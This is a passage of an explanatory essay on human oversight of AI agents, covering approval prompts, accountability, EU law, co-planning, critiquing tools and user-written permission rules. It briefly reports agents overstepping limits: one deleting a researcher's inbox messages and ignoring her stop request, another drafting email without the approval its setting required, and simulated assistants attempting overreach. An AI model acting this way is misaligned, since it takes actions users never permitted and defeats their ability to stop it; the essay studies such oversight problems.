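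In four later experiments, people chose or were given one of several boxes, one of which held a prize. Choosers rated their own box slightly higher. With three boxes, they gave it a 35.6% chance on average, compared with 32.1% among people who were given one. But this can happen even if choosing changes nobody's mind. Suppose 30% of people start out believing that one box is lucky and has a 50% chance of holding the prize, while the rest think all three are equally likely. If people choose, the believers take the lucky box, and the average estimate is about 38%. If the boxes are assigned at random, most believers get one they consider unlucky, and the average is about 33%.

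The last two experiments supported this explanation. Before anyone had a box, 33% of people in one experiment and 26% in the other gave the boxes unequal chances, although the instructions said the chances were equal. Choosing a box did not raise the chance people gave their favourite.

Clark and Wohl accept that the act of choosing changes little, but they think the criticism may address too simple a version of Langer's idea. People who play their children's birthdays already believe those numbers are special, and choosing lets them act on the belief. Langer also studied involvement, which Klusowski and colleagues did not test. When people learned their three lottery numbers over several days, 64% kept their ticket when offered one with better odds, compared with 32% of those who learned the numbers all at once. A user who has answered 40 permission prompts is more involved in a task than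 one who has answered a single request, so involvement could still create an illusion of control, but Langer's ticket experiment is weak evidence for this.

### A small power to adjust

Most reviewers have some influence, unlike lottery players. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) studied people with real but small influence. In the first of three experiments, 288 people predicted how 20 high-school students had ranked on a mathematics test, for a bonus of up to $5. They could use a statistical model, but knew its predictions were off by an average of 17.5 percentiles.

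One group had to choose between the model's unchanged predictions and their own. A second group had the same choice, but those who chose the model could adjust every prediction by up to 10 percentiles. In a third group, those who chose the model could change any 10 of the 20 predictions. A fourth group saw the model's predictions and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

People were considerably more likely to choose the model when they could modify it, and this made their predictions more accurate. In the second experiment, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to how many people chose the model. In the third, people were about as satisfied with limited adjustments as with unlimited ones. People who could adjust the model also had a higher opinion of its performance than people who could not.

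People's adjustments often make a model's forecasts worse, but a group's forecasts can still improve if more of its members use the model because they can adjust it. Suppose people's own predictions are off by an average of 25 percentiles, and their adjustments raise the model's error from 17.5 to 19. The group's average error is 22 if 40% use a model they can't adjust, but 20.5 if 75% use one they can.

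Satisfaction is only weakly linked to the size of the adjustment users can make, so it can mislead someone designing an approval screen. A travel company could add a slider that changes the hotel price by at most five euros and find in a survey that its customers were happier, even though they still had almost no say in where they stayed.

### Is it a mistake to want a say?

People who prefer to be asked for approval may like having a say without overestimating their influence. In experiments on overconfidence, people often choose between winning a prize through their own performance and winning it in a random draw with known odds. Researchers usually conclude that people who bet on themselves when the draw offers better odds are overconfident, but these people may simply like having the result depend on them. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* estimates that this preference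 leads people to report beliefs about themselves that are 18% higher than their true ones, so someone who thinks she has a 50% chance would answer as if it were 59%. The paper estimates that at least 68% of apparent overconfidence is deliberate, but another version of the analysis gives at least 27%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Not everyone wants to choose. In one of Klusowski and colleagues' experiments, 69% of 152 people let chance pick from several identical-looking chocolates instead of picking one themselves. The traveller has a better reason to want a say, because she is spending her own money and risking her client's goodwill.

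A traveler's preference for approving bookings seems reasonable if she would keep it after learning how much difference her answer makes. Suppose she learns that she catches only one in 20 wrong bookings. She can still reasonably want to be asked because the trip is hers, but she was mistaken if she wanted to be asked because she thought she caught nearly all of them. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants do fairly well by this standard, since they knew how far they could adjust the model before they chose it.

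People sometimes benefit from mistakenly believing they have control. Clark and Wohl describe patients with panic disorder who breathed air enriched with carbon dioxide, which can provoke severe anxiety. Patients who believed a dial could reduce the gas panicked less, although the dial did nothing. An approval button that only reassured people might help in the same way, but a company should not count it as a safeguard.

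### Who answers for an approved mistake

The record of an approval also identifies someone to blame when something goes wrong. If the traveller arrives a day early, the log will show that she approved the flight, but it may not show that the assistant failed to read the client's last email.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the system and its makers, even if the operator had little control. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel went out when the system sent a valve the signal to close, whether or not the valve had closed.

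Olson describes a similar problem in aviation as a "responsibility-authority double bind", in which the pilot is responsible for the flight but can't take every action needed to control it. In 1994, the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally engaged a mode that made the aircraft climb away from the runway. The pilots kept trying to land, but they could not override the autopilot of that time by pushing on the controls. The aircraft crashed, killing 264 people. A pilot's authority can also be limited less obviously, by a planning aid that is too complex to assess. The pilot may be free to reject its advice but have no sound basis for doing so.

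One reply to Elish is that operators are sometimes careless. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged the driver but not the company, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed her failure to watch the road, but it also criticised Uber for doing too little about drivers' complacency. The operator and the company can both be at fault.

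People may check more carefully if they expect to answer for mistakes. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. But imposing accountability had made no clear difference to the professional pilots in the 1998 simulator study. Accountability also helps only if the reviewer could have found the error. The traveller could have opened one email, so she may be partly to blame. But the developer could have protected every user by making the assistant check for new messages before each booking.

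In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. He proposes that an agency first justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that its form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the agency could go ahead.

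The strongest reason to keep an official in the process is that she can hear objections. She may find few errors by reading files, but someone who has lost a benefit can tell her that the algorithm used the wrong address, and she can correct it if she has the authority. Green's proposal allows for this, since he does not want to remove people from every decision. One difficulty with it is that public review of an agency's finished proposal is also a form of approval at the end of the process, but this review takes place before the algorithm has affected thousands of people.

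### What European law asks

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Many systems for hiring, credit scoring and border control count as high-risk, but an ordinary travel assistant probably would not. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the article's term for a possible tendency to rely too much on the system.

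Awareness alone may not achieve much, since teaching Skitka's students about automation errors did not help them notice the events their aid missed. The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and apply to the companies that supply or use the system, not to an employee who made the wrong decision.

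Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Whether they work independently could matter a good deal. Olson notes that a second crew member catches relatively few errors in the cockpit because both pilots share much the same view of the situation.

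These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 22 of the older General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that are based "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. The word "solely" gives companies a reason to add a person who approves whatever the computer recommends. European data protection authorities have said that token approval is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

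In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice dealt with a related way around the rule. A lender in Germany had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA for her data and an explanation of the score, it gave her only a general account of its method. It argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide on a loan. It reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not get an explanation from SCHUFA, or from the lender, which might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

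The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led lenders to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice did not say how often a lender must follow a score for the rule to apply. Even where Article 22 applies, it permits automated decisions under some conditions, such as the explicit consent of the person affected. That person must then be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the result, so the remedy still depends on a human reviewer who is able and willing to change the decision.

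## Taking part while the plan is being made

The traveller sees the "Approve" button only after the assistant has chosen a flight, a hotel and the wording of two messages. Other designs involve her earlier. Some let her edit a draft, and some have her make the plan while the system checks it for faults. Others give her evidence without a recommendation, or make her think before she sees one. Most of these designs take more of her time than one click, and experiments have produced conflicting results on how much they improve decisions.

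### Drafts that the user can edit

In co-planning, the user and the system draft and edit the plan together before it runs. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, describe how their agent does this. With the Lisbon trip, it would go roughly as follows:

1. If the request is unclear, the agent asks the traveller a question about it.
2. It writes a plan as a list of steps in ordinary English.
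3. She rewrites steps, comments on them or requests a new plan, and repeats this until she presses "Accept Plan".
4. The agent starts work in a browser that she can see. She can pause it, pick a seat herself and hand control back.
5. If the agent gets stuck, it can ask her for help, but only after trying to solve the problem without her.
6. If the plan stops working, the agent drafts a new one and needs her approval again.

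It also sends permission prompts for actions its developers marked as irreversible, such as uploading a file. For doubtful cases, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to send one.

A draft plan can show that the user and the agent disagree about method, even when the request was clear. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a charger for a Microsoft laptop. The agent might reasonably plan to look on Amazon, while the user knows that only Microsoft's site sells the official charger. She can correct the plan in a few seconds before the search begins.

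But she can edit only what is in the draft. In three of the four sets of test tasks, the agent's plans had a median of two steps. A step such as "book a flight to Lisbon" doesn't specify the connection in Madrid, so accepting it leaves that choice to the agent.

The largest reported benefit comes from a test in which Mozannar and colleagues had a language model play the user on 162 questions that required web searches and work with files. When this simulated user had a human-written solution plan for each question, the share of correct answers rose from 30.3% to 51.9%. The agent asked for help on only 10% of the questions, but the simulated user also supplied the final answer to 18% of them, so better planning may explain only part of the gain. Most real users could not help as much as this simulated user, which was well informed and never got tired.

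The 12 people in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study often edited the planning tool's plans before running them, usually to add their own preferences. One found this easier than writing a plan from scratch. Three said the agent had not followed their changes, and three disliked having to approve the revised plan after asking for a change.

*Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) builds a co-planning tool for scientists into a document editor. A researcher highlights a question in her notes, and the agent proposes several plans. She picks one, edits it, and assigns each step to the agent or to herself. The agent pauses when it reaches one of her steps. She can also correct the result of a step before the next one uses it, for example by removing irrelevant papers from a list. The agent replaces any later steps that no longer make sense after her edits.

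Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa on open questions from their own projects, and also used a chat window connected to the same agent. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the chat; p = 0.005). With Cocoa, they spent 34% of the session reading the agent's output and 15% correcting it, compared with 54% and 3% with the chat. But they rated the two systems equally useful, and no independent judge assessed the results, so Cocoa may or may not have led to better research.

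Participants left most of the agent's proposals unchanged. Of the 86 steps they completed, they edited 28 and reassigned 15. The steps may have been good, or participants may have accepted them because they were already in the plan.

Most participants also gave every step to the agent, although nine doctoral students interviewed earlier had wanted to keep the higher-level reasoning for themselves. Some participants were curious about what the agent could do, and others felt short of time. When seven of the 16 used Cocoa for a week on their own work, they kept more steps for themselves, such as close reading and developing arguments. Like the pilots who sketched their own routes, they may have noticed things that a summary would leave out.

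### An experiment with six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user involvement in planning and in execution separately. Its 248 online participants worked through six tasks with an assistant built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model by then. The assistant acted in a simulation, so it moved no real money. Participants received a small bonus for each good plan and each correct result.

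The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 60 to 64 people. One group could only watch, one could edit the plan, one could step in during execution, and one could do both. Editors could add, delete, rewrite or split steps. People who took part in execution saw each action before it ran and could let it proceed, comment on it or replace it with their own.

Three of the draft plans were flawed and three were sound. The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5 before and after editing.

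| Task | Draft plan | After editing | Correct: watched only | Correct: execution | Correct: planning | Correct: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency trades | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card debt | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
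| Book return flights | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

*Average plan ratings, and the share of people in each group whose task ended with a correct result.*

#### Repairs and damage

In the currency task, the draft plan put both trades into one step. The software turned each step into a single action, so the second trade never happened. Only people who could edit the plan could split the step. The improvement in those groups was statistically significant, but only 10% and 13% of participants got the right result.

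The plan for the Japan trip was sound, but while carrying it out the assistant often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Approving the plan in advance would not have prevented this mistake. About 22% of people who could step in during execution ended with a correct trip, compared with about 5% of those who could not.

Editing also significantly lowered average plan quality in four of the six tasks, including all three that began with sound drafts. In the alarm task, the share of correct results fell from 95% to 75% among people who could not step in later, and from 89% to 82% among those who could.

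Editing significantly affected results only in the currency and alarm tasks. If every flawed draft were like the currency plan and every sound one like the alarm plan, editing by people who could not step in later would add 10 percentage points when the draft was flawed and subtract 20 when it was sound. It would help overall only if more than two-thirds of drafts were flawed. For people who could step in later, the figures are 13 and 7, which lowers the threshold to about 35%. Two tasks are far too few for a real estimate, but as agents improve and more of their drafts are sound, routine editing will have fewer mistakes to fix and more chances to damage a good plan.

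This applies only when a task has a fixed right answer. Participants could not edit plans to suit their own preferences, which was the main reason Magentic-UI's users edited theirs. Swapping an airport hotel for one in the centre, for example, is not an error. Participants had also just learned from a tutorial that each step could contain only one action, and this rule may have caused some of the damage.

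#### Trust in sound and flawed plans

He and colleagues had expected involvement to make people better at trusting good plans and distrusting bad ones. They counted a judgement as correct if someone trusted a plan with a perfect rating or distrusted a plan with a lower rating. In every group, an average of 50% or 51% of judgements were correct. Someone who trusted all six drafts would have scored 50%.

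Judging by the published figures, people in the two groups that could not edit trusted about 87% of the sound plans and about 87% of the flawed ones. Their sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell the two apart, was therefore roughly zero. The researchers suspect that the plans' clear structure made even the flawed ones look convincing.

The measure may be unfair to the participants, because they were asked whether the plan could lead to a correct result. The credit card plan counted as flawed but led to a correct result for 78% of the people who only watched, while the plan for Japan counted as sound and almost always failed. People's trust in the finished result is a fairer test, and taking part in execution did not significantly improve that either.

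Editing the plan also raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and taking part in execution raised effort. People were less confident about the stages they took part in. Those who both edited the plan and took part in execution took so long that the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the expected 30.

The experiment supported none of its four hypotheses about trust and performance. The researchers conclude that taking part in execution helped more consistently than taking part in planning, and they recommend fitting involvement to the task and the user. These figures support letting people correct actions more than they support asking people to polish every plan, though correcting actions clearly helped only with the trip to Japan.

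### When the plan stands in for the work

About a third of the results in that experiment were wrong even when the plan had a perfect rating. This is a problem for anyone who checks the plan and then assumes the agent followed it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports that some professional developers do this, based on interviews with 17 developers who use coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, the researchers' own company.

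The interviews showed four kinds of oversight work: control beforehand, co-planning, live monitoring and later review. These categories partly reflect the interview questions, which were about what developers did before, during and after an agent's work. Control beforehand includes standing rules, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.

Developers put effort into planning with the agent because changing a design is easier than changing finished code. They questioned the agent about its plan and sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves as a guide. They also split large tasks into small parts that they could test separately. One developer had learned not to leave an agent alone with a whole project, because it would make a technical decision in one place and a different one hours later.

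Developers struggled to judge how much detail to give the agent. They felt they were overexplaining simple things, but the agent misread their goals when they left too much out. At some point, writing the instructions takes more work than the agent saves.

The developers seldom watched their agents live. Dhanorkar and colleagues think this was because the tasks were small and quick. Correcting an agent partway through was also unreliable. One developer found that agents rarely got back on track and had to stop them, rewrite the request and start again. Taking over and handing back may therefore be harder than it looks in a description of the interface.

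Developers mentioned later review most often. Each correction meant more reviewing, because the agent might have changed something else at the same time. To save effort, developers skimmed the output, relied on tests, or treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done (one said, "I just look at the plan").

Today's coding agents follow plans much better than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so this shortcut will often work. It fails when an agent does something the plan doesn't mention. A developer who spent an hour on the plan may be particularly unlikely to look for that, because she feels she already knows what the code does. The researchers can't tell from the interviews how often this happens, because they recorded what developers said and didn't check their code.

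### Systems that check the user's plan

In a critiquing system, the usual roles are reversed: the user proposes a solution and the software looks for faults in it. DRDC Valcartier, a Canadian defence research centre, describes such systems as suitable for open-ended problems because they can work with limited knowledge. If the traveller picks a flight that lands at midnight, the assistant needs only a timetable to warn her that the last train leaves at eleven, and doesn't need to know which trip she would like best.

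The best-known test comes from blood banks, where technologists may have to identify the antibodies in a patient's blood before a transfusion. They test the blood against sample cells and rule out possibilities, and a mistake along the way can rule out the right answer. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who used a critiquing program with others who had no computer support. Those with the program made significantly fewer misdiagnoses across four cases (p < 0.000005). The researchers published a fuller evaluation, *Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support*, in 1999.

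Such a result is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison group had no help, so the result doesn't show that criticism works better than a recommendation. A pilot study of 32 certified technologists by Guerlain, Smith and Obradovich (2020, online edition) comes closer to making that comparison. In one design, the computer completed parts of the analysis when the technologist requested it. In the other, it monitored the technologist's own analysis and criticised it. Technologists made 29% more errors with the first design.

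A likely reason is that people who do the analysis themselves know the case well enough to judge the criticism. They also start before seeing a computer's answer. But a critic that finds nothing wrong may encourage an omission error, because its silence can look like approval. If the assistant has information about trains but not passports, the traveller may take the lack of a warning to mean that her passport is valid. Critiquing also saves less work than delegation, because she still has to plan the trip herself, which she may have bought the assistant to avoid.

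### Evidence without a verdict

The computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a design he calls "evaluative AI" in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). The system shows evidence for and against each option and does not have to recommend one. The person can start with her own hypothesis and test it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to images of skin, showing users evidence for and against different cancer diagnoses.

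That tool scores evidence with a quantity called the weight of evidence. For a hypothesis h and a piece of evidence e, it is

w = ln[P(e | h) / P(e | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. Suppose the traveller is checking whether her meeting is still on Thursday. Her calendar shows it on Thursday, which would happen 95% of the time if the meeting were still that day and 50% of the time if the client had moved it. The weight is ln(0.95/0.50), or about 0.64. The client then mentions Friday in an email, which would happen 10% of the time if the meeting were on Thursday and 80% of the time if it were not. The weight is ln(0.10/0.80), or about −2.08.

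If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their weights add up to −1.44. If the probability of Thursday started at 50%, it is now about 19%. An approval screen that showed only "Meeting: Thursday" would have hidden this conflict. But the total is close to a verdict, and a busy user may look only at which option scores highest. The method also doesn't help if the assistant never read the email.

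Experiments on evaluative AI have produced conflicting results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that it led to more accurate decisions and less reliance on the system than either a recommendation or an explanation alone, though people were slightly more likely to rely too little on it than on a recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no improvement in decisions, and participants engaged only superficially with the arguments for and against. In Benk and Miller's study, participants who explored evidence without a recommendation were no more accurate either.

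These results may differ because evidence helps people who use it, but many people don't. A traveller choosing between two hotels might read four arguments about each, but she probably wouldn't do that for 50 permission prompts. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* accepts that recommendations may be the best approach for some purposes, such as making decisions at scale.

### Making people think first

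A system can make people work a little before they see its recommendation, rather than withhold it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such designs, which they call cognitive forcing functions. In the first, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then revise it. In the second, they had to wait for the recommendation. In the third, they saw it only if they asked for it.

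An experiment with 199 participants compared these designs with two that showed a recommendation and an explanation straight away, and with no AI at all. Forced thinking significantly reduced overreliance, meaning people followed fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Forced thinking also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

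A company that chose its approval screen by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the designs that worked best. People may also have good reasons to dislike these designs. A ten-second wait before each of 50 permission prompts adds more than eight minutes to a session, nearly all of it spent on harmless requests. A design that leads people to follow wrong advice less often does not always improve their decisions, because they may also reject more good advice, as the veterinary radiologists did when they answered first.

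Mitchell and colleagues argue for adding friction at carefully chosen points, because people do not easily switch from quick to careful thinking in the middle of a task. That seems more practical than slowing down every decision. The traveller might have to enter the meeting date herself before the assistant books a non-refundable flight, but not before it reserves a hotel she can cancel. The pause may become less effective over time, since people could get used to it as they do to warnings.

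### Time, errors and remaining anchors

No experiment has compared all these designs on the same task. The table combines the findings above with some inference, particularly in the last column.

| Design | Extra time for the user | Errors it suits best | What can still anchor her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a draft | Minutes per plan | Wrong assumptions about what she wants | The draft |
| Stepping in during execution | Depends on how closely she watches | Actions that depart from the plan | Work already done |
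| Critique of her own plan | Most of the planning | Faults the system can recognise | Her first idea |
| Evidence without a verdict | Reading and weighing it | One-sided reasoning | The choice and order of evidence |
| Deciding before seeing advice | Often little, if the decision is quick | Copying wrong advice | Her first answer |
| A forced wait | The length of the wait | Hasty approval | The proposal, once it appears |

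Editing lets the traveller change the hotel without rejecting the whole trip. But she still starts from the agent's proposal, and may choose a better flight without asking whether she needs to travel. The steps users left unedited in Cocoa and the widespread trust in the flawed plans in He and colleagues' study are consistent with anchoring on the draft, but neither study tested for it. A researcher could ask half of the participants to write down their goals and a rough plan before seeing the agent's draft, then compare their final plans with those of the other half.

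Asking users questions before any draft exists may be an easier way to involve them. Five of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI wanted more questions when a task was underspecified, such as their budget for a restaurant, and two preferred to answer several at once. The assistant could ask the traveller to confirm the date of the meeting, her price limit and where she wants to stay. She could answer in less than a minute, before any itinerary could influence her. The wording would still matter, because "Where would you like to stay?" lets her say she would like to stay with a friend, an option that "airport or city centre?" leaves out.

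## Setting rules before the system acts

If the assistant asks the traveller for her price limit before it drafts an itinerary, her answer applies to that trip, whereas a standing rule with the same limit can apply to every later trip too. She writes the rule once, with no finished proposal in front of her, but she has to decide about bookings nobody has suggested yet.

### Calling a play

In the early 2000s, engineers wanted one operator to supervise several unmanned aircraft, which would leave too little time to steer each one. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, proposed that people delegate to machines much as they delegate to staff. They modeled this on a sports team's playbook, where the coach calls a play by name and the players already know most of what it involves.

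Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft. The operator picks a mission type, such as "Airfield Denial". The software has a stored model of that task, so the operator needn't explain that the aircraft must fly in, attack and fly out, but must supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. The operator can then press "Finish Plan" and leave the rest to the software, or open any part of the plan and specify it by hand. The software reports when it can't follow the instructions, for example because the target is beyond the aircraft's range. The shortest usable set of instructions took five selections.

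Miller lists five kinds of instruction, though the prototype handled only plans and things to include. The table applies all five to the trip.

| Instruction | On the trip | What the assistant must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get me to the client's office in time for the meeting | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| Plan | Book the 6:40 on Thursday, then the metro | Follow the steps whatever the outcome, or report that it can't |
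| Something to avoid | No changes of plane | Avoid it, or report that it can't |
| Something to include | A room within walking distance of the office | Include it, or report that it can't |
| Policy | An hour of travel costs me 20 euros | Choose the option with the best total |

If the client moves the meeting to Friday, an assistant working toward the goal should change the flight, while one following the plan would still send the traveller on Thursday.

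Policies are for people who must give instructions well in advance, for circumstances they can't foresee. Each policy puts a value on some outcome, and the software adds up the values for every option. Say the traveller counts each hour of travel as a cost of 20 euros, a change of planes as 40, and landing after ten at night as 50. A direct flight for 300 euros takes three hours and lands at eleven at night, so it totals 410. A flight through Madrid for 230 euros takes five hours and lands at six, so it totals 370. The policy selects the Madrid flight, whereas a ban on changing planes would have selected the direct one, which is worse by her own figures. But she may not know what an hour is worth to her, and a wrong figure would affect every booking.

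The best-known tests of playbooks used simulated robots. *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) reports three experiments in which people supervised up to eight robots in a game of capture the flag against an equal number of opponents. They could call plays, steer robots by setting points on a map, or do both. In the first experiment, a playbook interface led to more successful and shorter missions when the opponent might either attack or defend. In the second, people did best when they could combine plays with manual control, though they reported a slightly higher workload. In the third, which compared eight interfaces, the more flexible ones helped people supervising four robots but not those supervising eight.

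One possible reason is that choosing how to give an order takes time, and people with eight robots had no spare time. If so, it might help to choose before the game starts. The experiments don't test this, because they let players give new orders throughout and measured success in the game, not how well instructions written in advance worked later.

### Mistakes in if-then rules

Home automation is closer to what the traveller would do, because ordinary people write rules, such as "if I arrive home after dark, turn on the hall light", and then leave them running. In *Practical Trigger-Action Programming in the Smart Home* (2014), Blase Ur and colleagues tested 226 people and found that beginners quickly learned to write rules with several conditions or actions.

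Predicting what a rule will do is harder. Justin Huang and Maya Cakmak (2015) found that people interpret the same rule in different ways, partly because some conditions are events, which happen at one moment, and others are states, which last. Under the rule "if the temperature rises above 25 degrees while I am at home, turn on the fan", the fan stays off if someone comes home when it is already 28 degrees, because the temperature rose above 25 before she arrived.

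In *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (2019), Will Brackenbury and colleagues identified ten kinds of mistake in such rules. They then showed 153 people a series of rules, half of which contained one of these mistakes. For most kinds of mistake, people were worse at predicting what the faulty rules would do than what the correct ones would do.

Permission rules usually depend less on timing, so mistakes are more likely to be about what a rule covers. "No hotels over 200 euros" could mean per night or for the whole stay. "Ask before messaging a client" may or may not cover the client's secretary. These mistakes can also be harder to notice. A fan that stays off is obvious on a hot day, but when an "allow" rule is too broad, the only sign is that the system doesn't ask before acting.

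### From an action to a decision

Telling an agent about a rule does not ensure that anything enforces it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A safer arrangement puts a separate program between the agent and its tools. Yan built one that works in four steps:

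1. It assigns each tool to one or more classes. When the agent first finds a tool, a language model reads the tool's name, description and list of inputs, and labels what the tool can do, such as spend, send or delete. The program stores the labels.
2. When the agent tries to use the tool, the program looks up every rule that covers those labels.
3. If several rules match, the strictest wins. "Never" overrides "ask", and "ask" overrides "allow".
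4. If no rule matches, the classification fails, or the model's confidence is below 0.6, the program asks the user.

In the Lisbon example, the traveller might allow searches and calendar changes, require the assistant to ask before it spends money or sends anything, and forbid it from ever sharing identity documents.

| Action | Labels | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare fares | Search | Allow | Runs |
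| Pay for the flight | Spend | Ask | Asks her |
| Email a passport scan to the hotel | Send, identity documents | Ask, never | Blocked |
| Hold a room using a tool with a vague description | Spend (low confidence) | Ask, because of the doubt | Asks her |
| Move the Friday call | Change calendar | Allow | Runs |

The last label is wrong because the calendar tool also emails a new invitation to everyone on the call, which its description doesn't mention. With the correct labels, "change calendar" and "send", the strictest matching rule would have been "ask". The model had assigned its label high confidence, so the fourth step did not help, and her colleagues heard about the new time before she had agreed to it.

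Yan tested the classifier on 100 previously unseen tools, many chosen because they were ambiguous or risky. It gave exactly the same labels as human annotators for 69% of them and agreed on the main action for 90%. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have let through. Referring doubtful cases to the user cut the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. If one tool in ten belongs to a forbidden class, that means about nine more unnecessary prompts for each extra tool caught.

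A wrong label can also do more damage than a wrong answer to a permission prompt, because the answer covers one action while the stored label applies every time the agent uses the tool. The program labels what a tool can do in general, without reading the details of each request, so it treats a payment of 5 euros the same as one of 5,000. Enforcing a price ceiling would require software that also reads the amount.

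Permission settings in commercial products may not work as their names suggest. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five products in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. With "Needs approval" selected, it once created an email draft without asking, and said it had inferred permission from the request. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably have expected to be asked first.

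### What 35 people did with their own rules

Yan also ran an experiment on whether rules protect people better than prompts do. The analysis covers 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each spent about 11 minutes supervising an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the user's task.

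People in the first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model let eight required actions run and passed the other ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. People in the third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never", with nothing preselected, for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group. Yan assigned every action to its category in advance, so classification errors could not affect the results.

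| | Approved every action (34 people) | Model reviewed first (44) | Set their own rules (35) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, the rule-setters blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with a model (3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. All three groups let most of the required actions through. The rule-setters saw fewer prompts than people who approved every action, but did not reliably save time overall.

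Of the 140 rules that people set, 114 were "ask", which left the decision until the action came up. Another 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Of the 35 people, 16 chose "ask" for all four categories. As a result, the system asked users about 199 of the group's 245 cases of overreach, and they approved 133 (66.8%). People who had to review every action approved 40.3% of the same kinds of request.

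| Overreach | Approved every action | Model reviewed first | Set their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
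| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |

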